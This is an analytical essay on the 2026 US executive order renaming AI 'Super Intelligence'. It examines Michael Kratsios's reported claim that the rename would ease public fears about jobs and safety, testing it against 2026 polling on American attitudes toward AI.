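# Michael Kratsios's Case That Renaming AI "Super Intelligence" Would Ease Fears About Jobs and Safety

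## How the US government came to call AI "Super Intelligence"

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks people associate with human intelligence, such as answering questions or recognising faces. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch of the US government to call it "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead. He had complained about the word "artificial" for more than a year. The White House opened a website, SI.gov, in October. Trump defended the change mainly as a matter of accuracy. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reportedly also claimed that the rebrand would give the technology a fresh image and calm worries about jobs and safety.

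Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. He was the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term. He is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, and in that role he was assigned to draft a legal definition of "Super Intelligence."

The executive branch uses "Super Intelligence", two capitalized words, for everything that US law already counts as AI, however modest its abilities. The older technical term "superintelligence", one word, means an intellect far better than humans at nearly every mental task. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes superintelligence as typically hypothetical.

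### From a complaint to an order

The earliest complaint about AI's name in the timeline in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) dates from July 2025, when Trump was launching the AI Action Plan, his administration's main statement of AI policy. "I don't like the name artificial anything," he told the audience, and he asked for someone to straighten it out. He described the technology as "pure genius". Hendrix took the remark at the time for another improvised riff.

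Trump returned to the idea in December 2025, when he suggested "supreme intelligence" at the signing of an order that directs the Department of Justice to fight state laws on AI. The order, dated 11 December, is titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), so the president was still using the old name in the titles of his own documents.

Nine months later, the idea became policy within ten days. On 19 September 2026, Trump opened a poll on Truth Social, his social media platform. Hendrix quotes the options "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". Three days later, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all United States documents, and he hoped the world's, would instead use "super" in place of "artificial" from then on. He said it was more accurate and sounded better. His remark "Let's see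 if I have any power" suggests he was unsure how widely the change would be adopted.

Officials began using the new name before a formal instrument was in place. A State Department official told American diplomats to replace the old term in their documents and positions and to say "SI" in all remarks. Kratsios used the new name the next day, 23 September, in a speech to the UN Security Council.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a second vote, in which Trump asked his followers to choose between "superior intelligence" and "super intelligence". They cast over 50,000 votes, 65% of them for "super intelligence". According to Stanciuc, the order cites no other consultation. The vote is very weak evidence of what Americans want to call the technology, because only Trump's followers on his own platform who chose to take part voted, he had already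 announced the winning name at the UN, and voters could not choose to keep the old name.

On Tuesday 29 September, Trump signed the executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The signing followed a White House summit with technology executives, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

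Accounts differ slightly on what the executives signed. Stanciuc describes two pages that Trump posted from "the document", the second signed by him and six company leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Compton says the executives signed a separate accord. This is more likely, because an executive order needs only the president's signature, and on 4 October Trump himself referred to a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with technology companies. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log by Inside the Suits that checks official statements against documents, reports finding no copy of the accord on the White House site by the evening of 5 October.

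Trump's post of 4 October also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", with the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. The Federal Register had published the renaming order on 2 October as Executive Order 14434.

### What the order requires

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and this one binds executive departments and agencies. It does not bind Congress, the courts, the states or the public. Businesses, researchers and journalists may still say "AI", as Silverman (2026) points out in *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*. Trump has broad authority over the words the executive branch uses. Silverman cites the Supreme Court's government-speech doctrine, which gives a government wide freedom to choose its words when it speaks for itself.

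Under the central passage, agencies "shall use" the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old ones, and "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old ones "in any applicable setting". The first requirement is an ordinary style rule, but the second is stranger because, on a plain reading, it also governs how an agency treats the old terms when somebody else uses them. The rule covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that is not itself law.

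The executive order applies only going forward, so existing regulations, contracts, grants and earlier presidential actions keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*. Trump also gave agencies no deadline for switching, so a federal web page that still says "AI" has not missed one. Inside the Suits therefore uses such pages to measure how quickly agencies adopt the new term, not whether they comply with the order.

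The order's provisions apply "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Stanciuc takes the phrase as an admission that the order may not reach very far. That reading is a little harsh, because many presidential orders contain similar wording. But the law does limit this order, since a president cannot override an act of Congress because he prefers different terminology, and Congress has written "artificial intelligence" into a number of statutes.

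The order takes its definition of SI from one of those statutes, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That definition covers programs that suggest films as well as the most advanced chatbots. The order therefore changes the name but not which systems it covers. It also places no new restriction or safeguard on any AI system, so if it eases public worry, the new name would have to be the cause.

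The legal definition may change later. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of SI, possible changes to the existing definition of AI, and any further steps the president might take. Wiley Rein expects the review to affect several laws, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the provisions behind federal work on AI standards. Only Congress can enact the legislation. In the meantime, new agency documents use "SI" while statutes, state laws and contracts use "AI". Dickey, a lawyer writing for privacy professionals, points out in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that this creates a practical difficulty, because the two terms are not guaranteed to cover the same systems in every setting.

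### The reasons the White House gave

In the passage that Hendrix quotes, the order says that federal terminology should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" and "limitless opportunities". It adds that "Super Intelligence" better captures the technology's promise and rapid advance. A second argument is that the new name is more accurate. As EconoTimes (2026) summarises it in *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies*, the most advanced systems do more than reproduce or automate parts of human intelligence. The White House made the same point in the *Fact Sheet* (2026) that it issued with the order. In Stanciuc's paraphrase, the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

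That argument has some merit. The old name goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, and the proposal started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. But Trump made a different complaint at the UN, where he argued that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He was objecting to the word's everyday associations, which have little to do with whether machines imitate people. The accuracy argument is also hard to reconcile with the order's definition, which covers every simple program that makes a recommendation. If the new name is right because the most advanced systems have outgrown the old one, it is hard to see why it should apply to those programs too.

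None of these reasons is about fear, and neither is the statement the White House gave Silverman on 27 October. In it, spokesperson Liz Huston said the government should use a name reflecting "the full promise and opportunities" of a field that the United States leads. Such a name might also reassure people, so Kratsios's claim is compatible with the official reasons, but it adds a prediction about public opinion that those reasons do not depend on.

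On the day of Huston's statement, Trump was trying to go further. In a Truth Social post, he asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would adopt "SI" and promised that "in short order" the government would officially ban the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else". He gave no date and cited no legal instrument. Agencies already had orders to drop the term, so only "everything else" could be new, and Trump did not define it.

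Giella reports that on 4 December he was still arguing that the new name was more accurate. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said, but he added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that some care was in order.

### SI.gov and the older AI.gov

The White House already had a website for AI policy, AI.gov, when Trump signed the order. SI.gov came afterwards, and the White House gave no launch date for it. When Inside the Suits loaded the White House home page on 2 October, the menu included "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov", but the words "Super Intelligence" did not appear anywhere on the page. They were still absent on 5 October. By 13 October SI.gov was online under the title *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, and was described there as the official home of the country's work in the field. It most likely opened in the week or so after 5 October, though it could have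 been online earlier without a link from the home page.

AI.gov changed in stages over the same weeks. On 2 October its title was "President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan", and the page used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". An archived copy from 8 October has the same title. By 13 October the White House had retitled the page "President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan" and put the name of the renaming order across the top. The text referred to a race for dominance in super intelligence and to "the largest SI ecosystem", but the links below it still offered "AI Education" and a "Presidential AI Challenge" for schools. SI.gov, which the White House also ran, already called these schemes "SI Education" and the "Presidential SI Challenge".

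The overlap had ended by 29 October, when Inside the Suits checked again. AI.gov carried the new site's title and did not use "AI" anywhere, making it in effect a second address for the new site. The White House menu read "Lead the World in SI" and linked to SI.gov, though one "AI.Gov" entry remained.

The White House has also applied the label to earlier policies, which the order does not require. SI.gov lists a July 2025 order on exporting American technology under the heading "The American SI Stack", though the label became official fourteen months later. The fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" of March 2026 and to the "SI policies" of the previous administration, which never used the term. It leaves the title of "America's AI Action Plan" unchanged. Trump was launching that plan when he first complained about the name.

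## What Kratsios argued, and what the argument needs

Kratsios reportedly claimed in October 2026 that renaming AI "super intelligence" would calm worries about jobs and safety. The claim is known only from a paraphrase, with no direct quotation, venue or exact date, so readers can't tell how confident he was or whether he gave any reasons.

OSTP's official record doesn't help much in tracing the remark. The White House page that lists the office's news has five items for October, including a speech Kratsios gave on 9 October at a summit called Science: A New Golden Age. None of the five titles mentions the rename or SI.gov. But the list is plainly incomplete, because it has nothing between 2 September and 4 October, although Kratsios addressed the UN Security Council in that time. He also speaks at events hosted by other organizations. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think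 tank, advertised one of them, a public conversation about the state of American science, in *Toward a New Golden Age of Science* (2026). If he made the remark at an outside event or in an interview, it could easily be missing from government pages.

It is safest to treat the claim as one that others attribute to Kratsios, and not to read a detailed theory into it. The argument is still worth testing, because pollsters can check its prediction about public opinion and many people in government and industry had reason to hope it was right.

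### What Kratsios had said about fear before the rename

Kratsios had raised the public's fear of AI several times earlier in the year, mostly as an obstacle to getting people to use it. He gave the fullest version in February, when he led the American delegation to an international AI summit in New Delhi. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, called adoption the "critical bottleneck" and said that uncertainty about regulation and a lack of public trust held it back in the United States. He said policies that safeguard the public interest are "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". He wanted Congress to build a national framework that would protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers.

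In the same speech he discussed the renaming of governments' meetings on AI, which had first been about safety, then "AI action" in Paris in 2025, and now "AI impact" in New Delhi. Kratsios welcomed the shift but doubted that the new titles were "much more than cosmetic", because too many international forums still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He wanted to "replace that fear with hope", and he warned that AI could otherwise go the way of nuclear power, which he said the world abandoned for decades.

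This passage is a good guide to what Kratsios thought a change of name could do. In February he liked the new names but suspected that they had changed little by themselves. He could hold that view and still think that renaming AI would ease public fears, because the audiences differ. Diplomats at a UN forum have professional reasons to keep discussing risk whatever their hosts call the meeting, while a word might more easily sway someone who rarely thinks about AI. But he would need to explain why a label should work better on voters than on delegates.

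Kratsios also thought some of the fear was misplaced. He told the summit that building AI policy around "safety and speculative risks" protected established companies from competition and shut developing countries out. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump officials at the time of the Paris summit commonly believed that people dramatically overstated the dangers of AI's capabilities. Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has complained of a "doomer industrial complex".

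Anyone who counts lower worry as a benefit of the new name is assuming that at least some of the worry is mistaken. If the fears are accurate, calming them could leave people worse prepared, for instance by persuading a young worker not to retrain.

In March, at a summit held by the news outlet Axios in Washington, an interviewer pressed Kratsios on voters' fears over jobs, child safety and changes to daily life, almost the same worries that the October claim mentions. The White House had published a four-page set of AI recommendations for Congress a week earlier. According to Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills*, he said the administration could be bullish on AI innovation and still address the public's growing fears. He kept returning to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge, under which large data center companies agreed to "build, bring or buy their own power" for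 each new site.

That pledge addresses fears of higher electricity bills, but not fears of losing a job or of what a chatbot might say to a child. Kratsios added that the recommendations would protect authors, musicians and film-makers from companies that use their work for free. This comes closer to addressing worries about livelihoods, though for a fairly small group of workers. He described the framework as still in its "early innings". So the administration already lacked a ready answer on jobs six months before Trump changed the name.

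In June, at a White House ceremony for the winners of the Presidential AI Challenge, a national competition for school students, Kratsios called AI "a magical technology" but said it "can and needs to be demystified". Tens of thousands of students had taken part and produced more than 2,500 projects, according to IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026). Some had built tools to improve local government or to protect their communities from hazardous chemicals. The organisers had already used the word "demystify" on the web page *Presidential AI Challenge*, where they promised that early training would "demystify this technology" and make students confident members of a workforce that uses AI.

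The name "Super Intelligence" fits that aim poorly. A student who has built a program to warn neighbours about chemicals has probably learned that AI is a tool, useful for some things and unreliable for others, but the new name suggests something above ordinary minds. A defender could reply that a few weeks of building things will shape a student's view far more than a label does. That is probably true, but it is an awkward reply for anyone who also expects the label to calm the public.

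In October Kratsios was still trying to win people over to AI, as he had been all year, but he argued for a different method, changing its name. From February to June he had proposed legislation, company pledges and practice in using the tools. Renaming AI would be much easier than any of those. He may well have meant it as an addition to them, and the paraphrase doesn't rule that out.

### How his reason differs from the others

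Trump has a different complaint about the old name. After the White House summit on 29 September, he called "artificial" a "fake word" and said it made the technology sound like a hoax, while the new name was "the exact opposite". Lawler (2026) countered in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that polls suggest most Americans already believe AI is no hoax, and that this is "why they're so worried".

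Trump wants people to take AI more seriously, and Kratsios reportedly wants them to worry about it less. A single name could do both if people are bothered by AI's fakery, such as invented facts and forged videos. But if they are bothered by its power, a name that makes it sound more powerful would lead them to take it more seriously without easing their worries.

The renaming order's argument that "Super Intelligence" is an accurate name doesn't depend on public opinion. Someone who accepts that argument could still defend the name if polls found that it terrified people. Kratsios argues that the name would ease fears, so his is the only one of these reasons that a rise in public worry would count against.

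Lawler describes a motive much closer to the one Kratsios reportedly gave. He writes that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley were worried that a public backlash against AI and data centers would hamper the technology's development, and that the new label was part of a broader effort to change the story. In his account, "super intelligence" is an attempt to evoke the technology's promise without the old name's "negative baggage", which includes local coalitions against data centers, young workers' anxiety about their careers, and AI insiders' warnings about catastrophe.

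Lawler published this on 1 October, two days after the signing, so the idea that the rename was meant to soften opposition was circulating from the start. But he does not attribute the motive to any named official, and representatives of the AI companies declined to discuss the name on the record. His account makes it more likely that somebody in Kratsios's position would say what Kratsios reportedly said, though it does not confirm that he said it.

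Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips fill most AI data centers, seems to be the executive keenest on the new name. Lawler reports that Huang used it repeatedly in a panel discussion at the White House and, after one slip, corrected himself with "I am going to get good at this." Huang has also begun to call data centers "super intelligence factories". Nvidia would benefit if that term caught on, because many communities oppose data centers over their size and demand for electricity, and Nvidia loses a large chip order each time a community blocks one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had used "superintelligence" in his company's branding long before the order, so the government's choice was convenient for Meta.

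### Four steps from a new name to less worry

Neither the paraphrase nor the renaming order explains how a new name would calm anybody. The most natural reconstruction has four steps:

1. The old name feeds fear. Some of the public's worry comes from the words "artificial intelligence" and what they have come to stand for, and not from the technology itself.
2. People adopt the new name, or at least hear it often enough for it to affect how they think.
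3. The new name has better associations than the old one.
4. Better associations lower people's worry about jobs and safety.

A soothing enough name might reduce worry even if the old one were harmless, but that would be harder to achieve, so a defender would naturally start by blaming the old name. The argument depends more on its other assumptions. It fails if the public never adopts the new name, likes it no better than the old one, or likes it better but remains just as afraid.

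The new name could also ease fears among people who adopt it but barely change national opinion. Suppose a quarter of Americans adopted the name, and the share of them who say they are worried about AI fell by four percentage points as a result. Worry across the whole country would fall by one point, which is too small a change to detect in an ordinary poll of a thousand people. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument needs both fairly wide adoption and a fairly strong effect.

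The case against the old name starts with the word "artificial", which in everyday English usually describes an inferior substitute, as in artificial flavouring. Few people like the idea of a substitute mind. "AI" has also been the villain's name in decades of films, and more recently it has appeared in headlines about layoffs. If readers feel worse when they see the term, before they have thought about any particular product, then the name itself is doing some harm.

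People in the industry believe that language affects public fear. In April 2026, when industry leaders were facing personal attacks, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that AI companies needed to get much better at talking about the technology. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* that Lehane wanted executives to tone down their rhetoric. Angelo's first example is a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. That warning would be just as alarming if Amodei had said "SI" instead. Lehane's complaint is decent evidence that executives' predictions can frighten people, but it is very little evidence that the name "AI" does.

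Trump has advantages that few people have when they try to get a new name adopted. He controls the wording of a huge volume of government documents, and the leaders of six large AI companies signed an accord with the new name in its title. He also has access to schools. A ten-year-old who enters the Presidential SI Challenge may learn the government's term before forming any opinion of AI, so such children are probably the best audience for the rename.

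Trump has also tried pressure, which may work against Kratsios. Scribner (2026), in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"*, noted that the White House was still using the term when Trump declared in early October that anyone saying "AI" was "THE ENEMY!" If saying "SI" becomes a way of showing support for the president, his opponents will avoid it, and the new name is unlikely to ease their fears about jobs and safety.

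As long as people understand "SI" as the government's word for AI, they will feel the same way about it as they do about AI. For the new name to have a fresh image, people must hear it often enough that it stops reminding them of the old one. That takes years of steady use, probably including use by people who have no particular reason to please the White House.

The most contestable part of the argument is that the new name has reassuring associations, but there is a reasonable case for it. In casual speech "super" is praise, as in "a super idea", and a superhero uses extraordinary strength on our behalf. The new name also drops "artificial", which bothers Trump because it suggests fakery. Someone who has never come across the older technical term "superintelligence" might well find "Super Intelligence" cheerful or a bit silly rather than frightening.

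People who know the older term "superintelligence" will be reminded that some researchers fear it could wipe us out. People who don't know the technical meaning may be uneasy too. "Super" can mean excellent, but it also means stronger, and a bookkeeper who is afraid of competing with a machine has little reason to be reassured by a name that suggests the machine is stronger. Of the two fears in the reported claim, the word seems especially unlikely to ease the one about jobs.

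If people do come to like the new name, they might worry less about AI. Most people have not read the safety tests and could not follow them if they had, so they may judge the dangers by whether they feel the technology is good or bad overall. A warmer feeling could make each danger seem a little smaller. Kratsios's claim is most plausible for people who are vaguely uneasy about AI but have no specific harm in mind.

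The argument is much less plausible for people whose worry comes from something they have seen. An illustrator who has lost clients to an image generator has lost income whatever the technology is called. "Safety" also covers several worries, including what a chatbot tells a teenager, the failure of systems that everyone relies on, and the loss of human control over AI altogether. A friendlier name might ease one of these worries and worsen another.

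The name has already come up during a real safety scare. On 13 November, with every flight in the United States grounded after a reported telecommunications failure, a journalist asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether an AI error might be involved. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, and added that "you just cannot rule out anything at this point." Hendrix thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking, and quoted social media users who found the correction absurd. This is only one exchange, and an odd one, but the correction didn't change how much reason anyone had to fear that AI had stopped the planes.

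### What visitors find on SI.gov

The White House built the SI.gov home page, as it stood on 13 October, around a race, though the site would be an obvious place to calm people if that was the purpose of the new name. The headline reads, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The reason given is that whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap the economic and security rewards". The White House did leave out the word "dominance", which it had used on AI.gov.

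The page then presents three of Trump's policies:

- The Genesis Mission is a programme to use AI in scientific research, and brings 15 federal agencies together with companies and the Department of Energy's national laboratories.
- A data center policy speeds up federal permits for construction.
- An export policy offers allies American technology "from chips to models to standards".

After these come the school programmes: training for students and teachers, the Presidential SI Challenge, and a pledge by companies to pay for education.

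The words "jobs" and "safety" don't appear on the page. The closest it comes to discussing jobs is to promise economic rewards for the country that wins, without indicating who will receive them, and to call for schools to become "SI ready". The older *Presidential AI Challenge* page did mention the workforce that students would be joining. On safety, the newer page only briefly mentions "frontier security in 2026", the latest stage in the president's series of executive orders, and doesn't explain what he is securing or against whom.

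The White House could defend this choice. Advertisers seldom begin by listing what customers dislike about a product, and a page that mentioned layoffs to deny them might leave visitors thinking about them. If the aim is a fresh image, then golden ages, national laboratories and schoolchildren are sensible material, and the page may work for visitors with no strong opinion.

It is hard to see what on the SI.gov home page would reassure worried visitors. A race is a poor image for that purpose, because racers are under pressure to go faster and take risks. The data center policy may even add to their worries, since the White House is advertising faster construction of buildings that many communities are trying to stop. The administration's answer to part of that opposition is the ratepayer pledge, which Kratsios cited repeatedly in March. The pledge is listed under "Key Initiatives" on the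 main White House menu but doesn't appear on the SI.gov home page.

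## What Americans fear about AI, and whether its name is a cause

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI when Trump renamed it. Kratsios's argument works only if some of that unease comes from the words "artificial intelligence". Pollsters used those words or the abbreviation in nearly every survey of 2026, so the headline figures don't show how much of the unease is about the name and how much is about the technology. But pollsters also recorded who worries, what they worry about and when the worry grew, which gives clues to its causes.

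### How worried Americans were in autumn 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, finishing the day before Trump signed the renaming order. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

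People can want AI to slow down without being afraid of it, but Quinnipiac University asked about fear more directly: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

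That question makes concern easy to express because it asks only what AI "could potentially" do. Stricter questions get lower percentages. In an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, conducted from 9 to 13 October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% called extinction from AI likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). About a third of Americans, then, seem to hold this fear strongly, and many more hold it mildly.

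In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data, a research publication based at Oxford, compares five surveys about AI, leaving out every poll that relied on volunteers. More people were negative than positive in all five, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answers that pollsters offered. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good. Roser's comparison makes it very unlikely that the negative results came from an oddly worded question. It doesn't test whether the name matters, though, because all five pollsters asked about AI.

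### Jobs and electricity bills

The October Ipsos poll has the best late-2026 measure of fears about jobs. Sixty-five percent of respondents, including majorities across age, party and income groups, saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. This fear has grown. In June, Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 3,488 adults how AI would affect American jobs over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024, and only 5% expected more.

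People worry less about their own jobs. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some hours to AI. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

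Saad's figure measures worry about technology in general. Many of those workers presumably had AI in mind, but their fear rose sharply on a measure that isn't specifically about "artificial intelligence". It would be a mistake to blame the name for the gap between Saad's 27% and Annenberg's 41%. Losing a few hours of work is much more likely than seeing a whole job become obsolete, so more people would worry about it whatever the cause.

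Americans seem to fear job losses that mostly haven't happened yet. Brown and Rothschild (2026) write in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that AI "may not be taking Americans' jobs yet", drawing on a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October. This supports Kratsios's case slightly, because if layoffs haven't caused the fear, something else has, and the name could be part of it. But Pew asked about the next 20 years, and someone who sees few layoffs now can still reasonably expect many later. A bookkeeper who has watched a chatbot do her month-end reports could expect them whatever the technology is called.

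Americans' expectations are also fairly specific. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey of over 7,300 adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs. Their overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. A poll a month earlier, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), found people optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned about jobs. A name that simply sounded sinister would be more likely to make people pessimistic about all of these things.

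In the October Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed having one in their own community. A Quinnipiac poll in March had found 65% against local data centers. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) lists electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) as the top reasons for opposition. The wider environmental worry has also grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

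A Politico poll shows how strongly cost affects these opinions. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% of respondents would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support dropped to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The technology had the same name in each version of the question, so its name cannot explain the drop. The ratepayer pledge that Kratsios cited in March at least addresses the complaint about energy bills.

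### Where the fear could come from

People's fear of AI could come from their image of it, from experiences such as higher electricity bills, or from the warnings of people who build or study it. A name mainly affects the image, since it may bring a film to mind. Kratsios's argument therefore depends on that image accounting for a good part of the fear.

Films probably did not do most to form that image, because people don't mainly fear machines that turn against us. When Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A third of the country is still a lot of people, but they may not all have got the idea from films, because the danger is now in the news. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe the loss of human control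 as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern.

People also fear a technological catastrophe when the question doesn't single out AI. In March, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. The figure was similar, at 43%, among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, who have better sources of information about computers than a label.

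The October Ipsos poll is better evidence that image matters, because 57% called AI bad for society but only 49% called it bad for them personally. Secondhand impressions may account for some of the difference, since people view the AI they know a little more favorably than the AI they hear about. The difference may also reflect concern for others, as when a retired teacher finds a chatbot handy but worries about AI's effect on her grandchildren's careers.

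#### Experience

People who haven't used AI are especially pessimistic about it. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) reports that 47% of Americans expect AI to affect society mostly or entirely negatively, compared with 62% of those who have seen others use it but have never used it themselves. This is consistent with Kratsios's argument, since people who have never used a product have little to judge it by except its name and reputation. But they may instead have avoided AI because they already disliked it.

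Worry about AI hasn't fallen as more people have tried the tools, as it should have if unfamiliarity were the main problem. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. In a single year during roughly the same period, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, also describes familiarity and dislike growing together. This doesn't prove that using AI turns people against it, but it is evidence against the hope that familiarity will ease their fears.

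Young adults give even more reason to doubt that hope. They grew up with computers, yet 65% of Americans under 30 told Ipsos that AI is bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that their concern is still rising, while the national figure has levelled off. They have most of their working lives ahead of them, which is a more natural explanation for their concern than special sensitivity to the word "artificial".

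Worry about work and money also seems to affect people's general view of AI. In a May poll, 51% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic. Concerns about economic fairness were central to that pessimism, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Here too, it is unclear which attitude causes the other, since a general dread of AI could make people expect the worst for the economy.

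Other objections concern how institutions use AI. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten people would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision about someone applying for a job, a loan or a college place, seeking parole or waiting for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would keep AI out of it altogether. In March, 79% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about technology's effects on children's development.

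#### Warnings

Americans heard many warnings about AI shortly before the September polls. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. About two-thirds of respondents in another September poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that this result followed warnings from industry figures. The timing suggests the warnings had an effect, but it can't show how large that effect was.

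The warnings don't seem to have changed what people expect in their own lives. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. If the warnings raised fear, they probably raised fear of catastrophe more than everyday worries about work and money.

How people respond to warnings about AI seems to depend on their politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, those figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The two groups probably diverged because they trust different people, and Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax. Party loyalty may not be the whole explanation, but both groups had heard the name "artificial intelligence" throughout, and it's hard to see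 how it could have made only liberals more worried.

Many people also distrust those who make AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a poll four months earlier by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies wanted AI to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power. But 71% also thought they wanted scientific and medical advances. A new name might improve the technology's image without improving the reputation of its makers.

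### Worry changed while the name stayed the same

Pew's long-running survey question shows most clearly how worry about AI has changed. In December 2022, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. By the following summer the figure was 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The increase came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when millions of people first tried a capable chatbot and well-known researchers began to warn publicly about extinction. Using chatbots and hearing the warnings could each explain the increase, but the name "AI" can't, because Pew used the same words in both surveys.

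Roser points out that Pew changed its wording after 2021, when it had asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognizing speech. The change made little visible difference to concern, which was 37% with the older wording and 38% a year later with the newer one. This is a weak test of the name, because both versions included "artificial intelligence" and other things may have changed in the meantime.

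Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened this year after improving for two years, and that young adults turned against it most strongly. The name stayed the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain the reversal. It could still add a steady amount of worry every year, which these trends wouldn't show. It could also become more frightening as people associate it with bad news, though the news would then be the main cause of the added fear.

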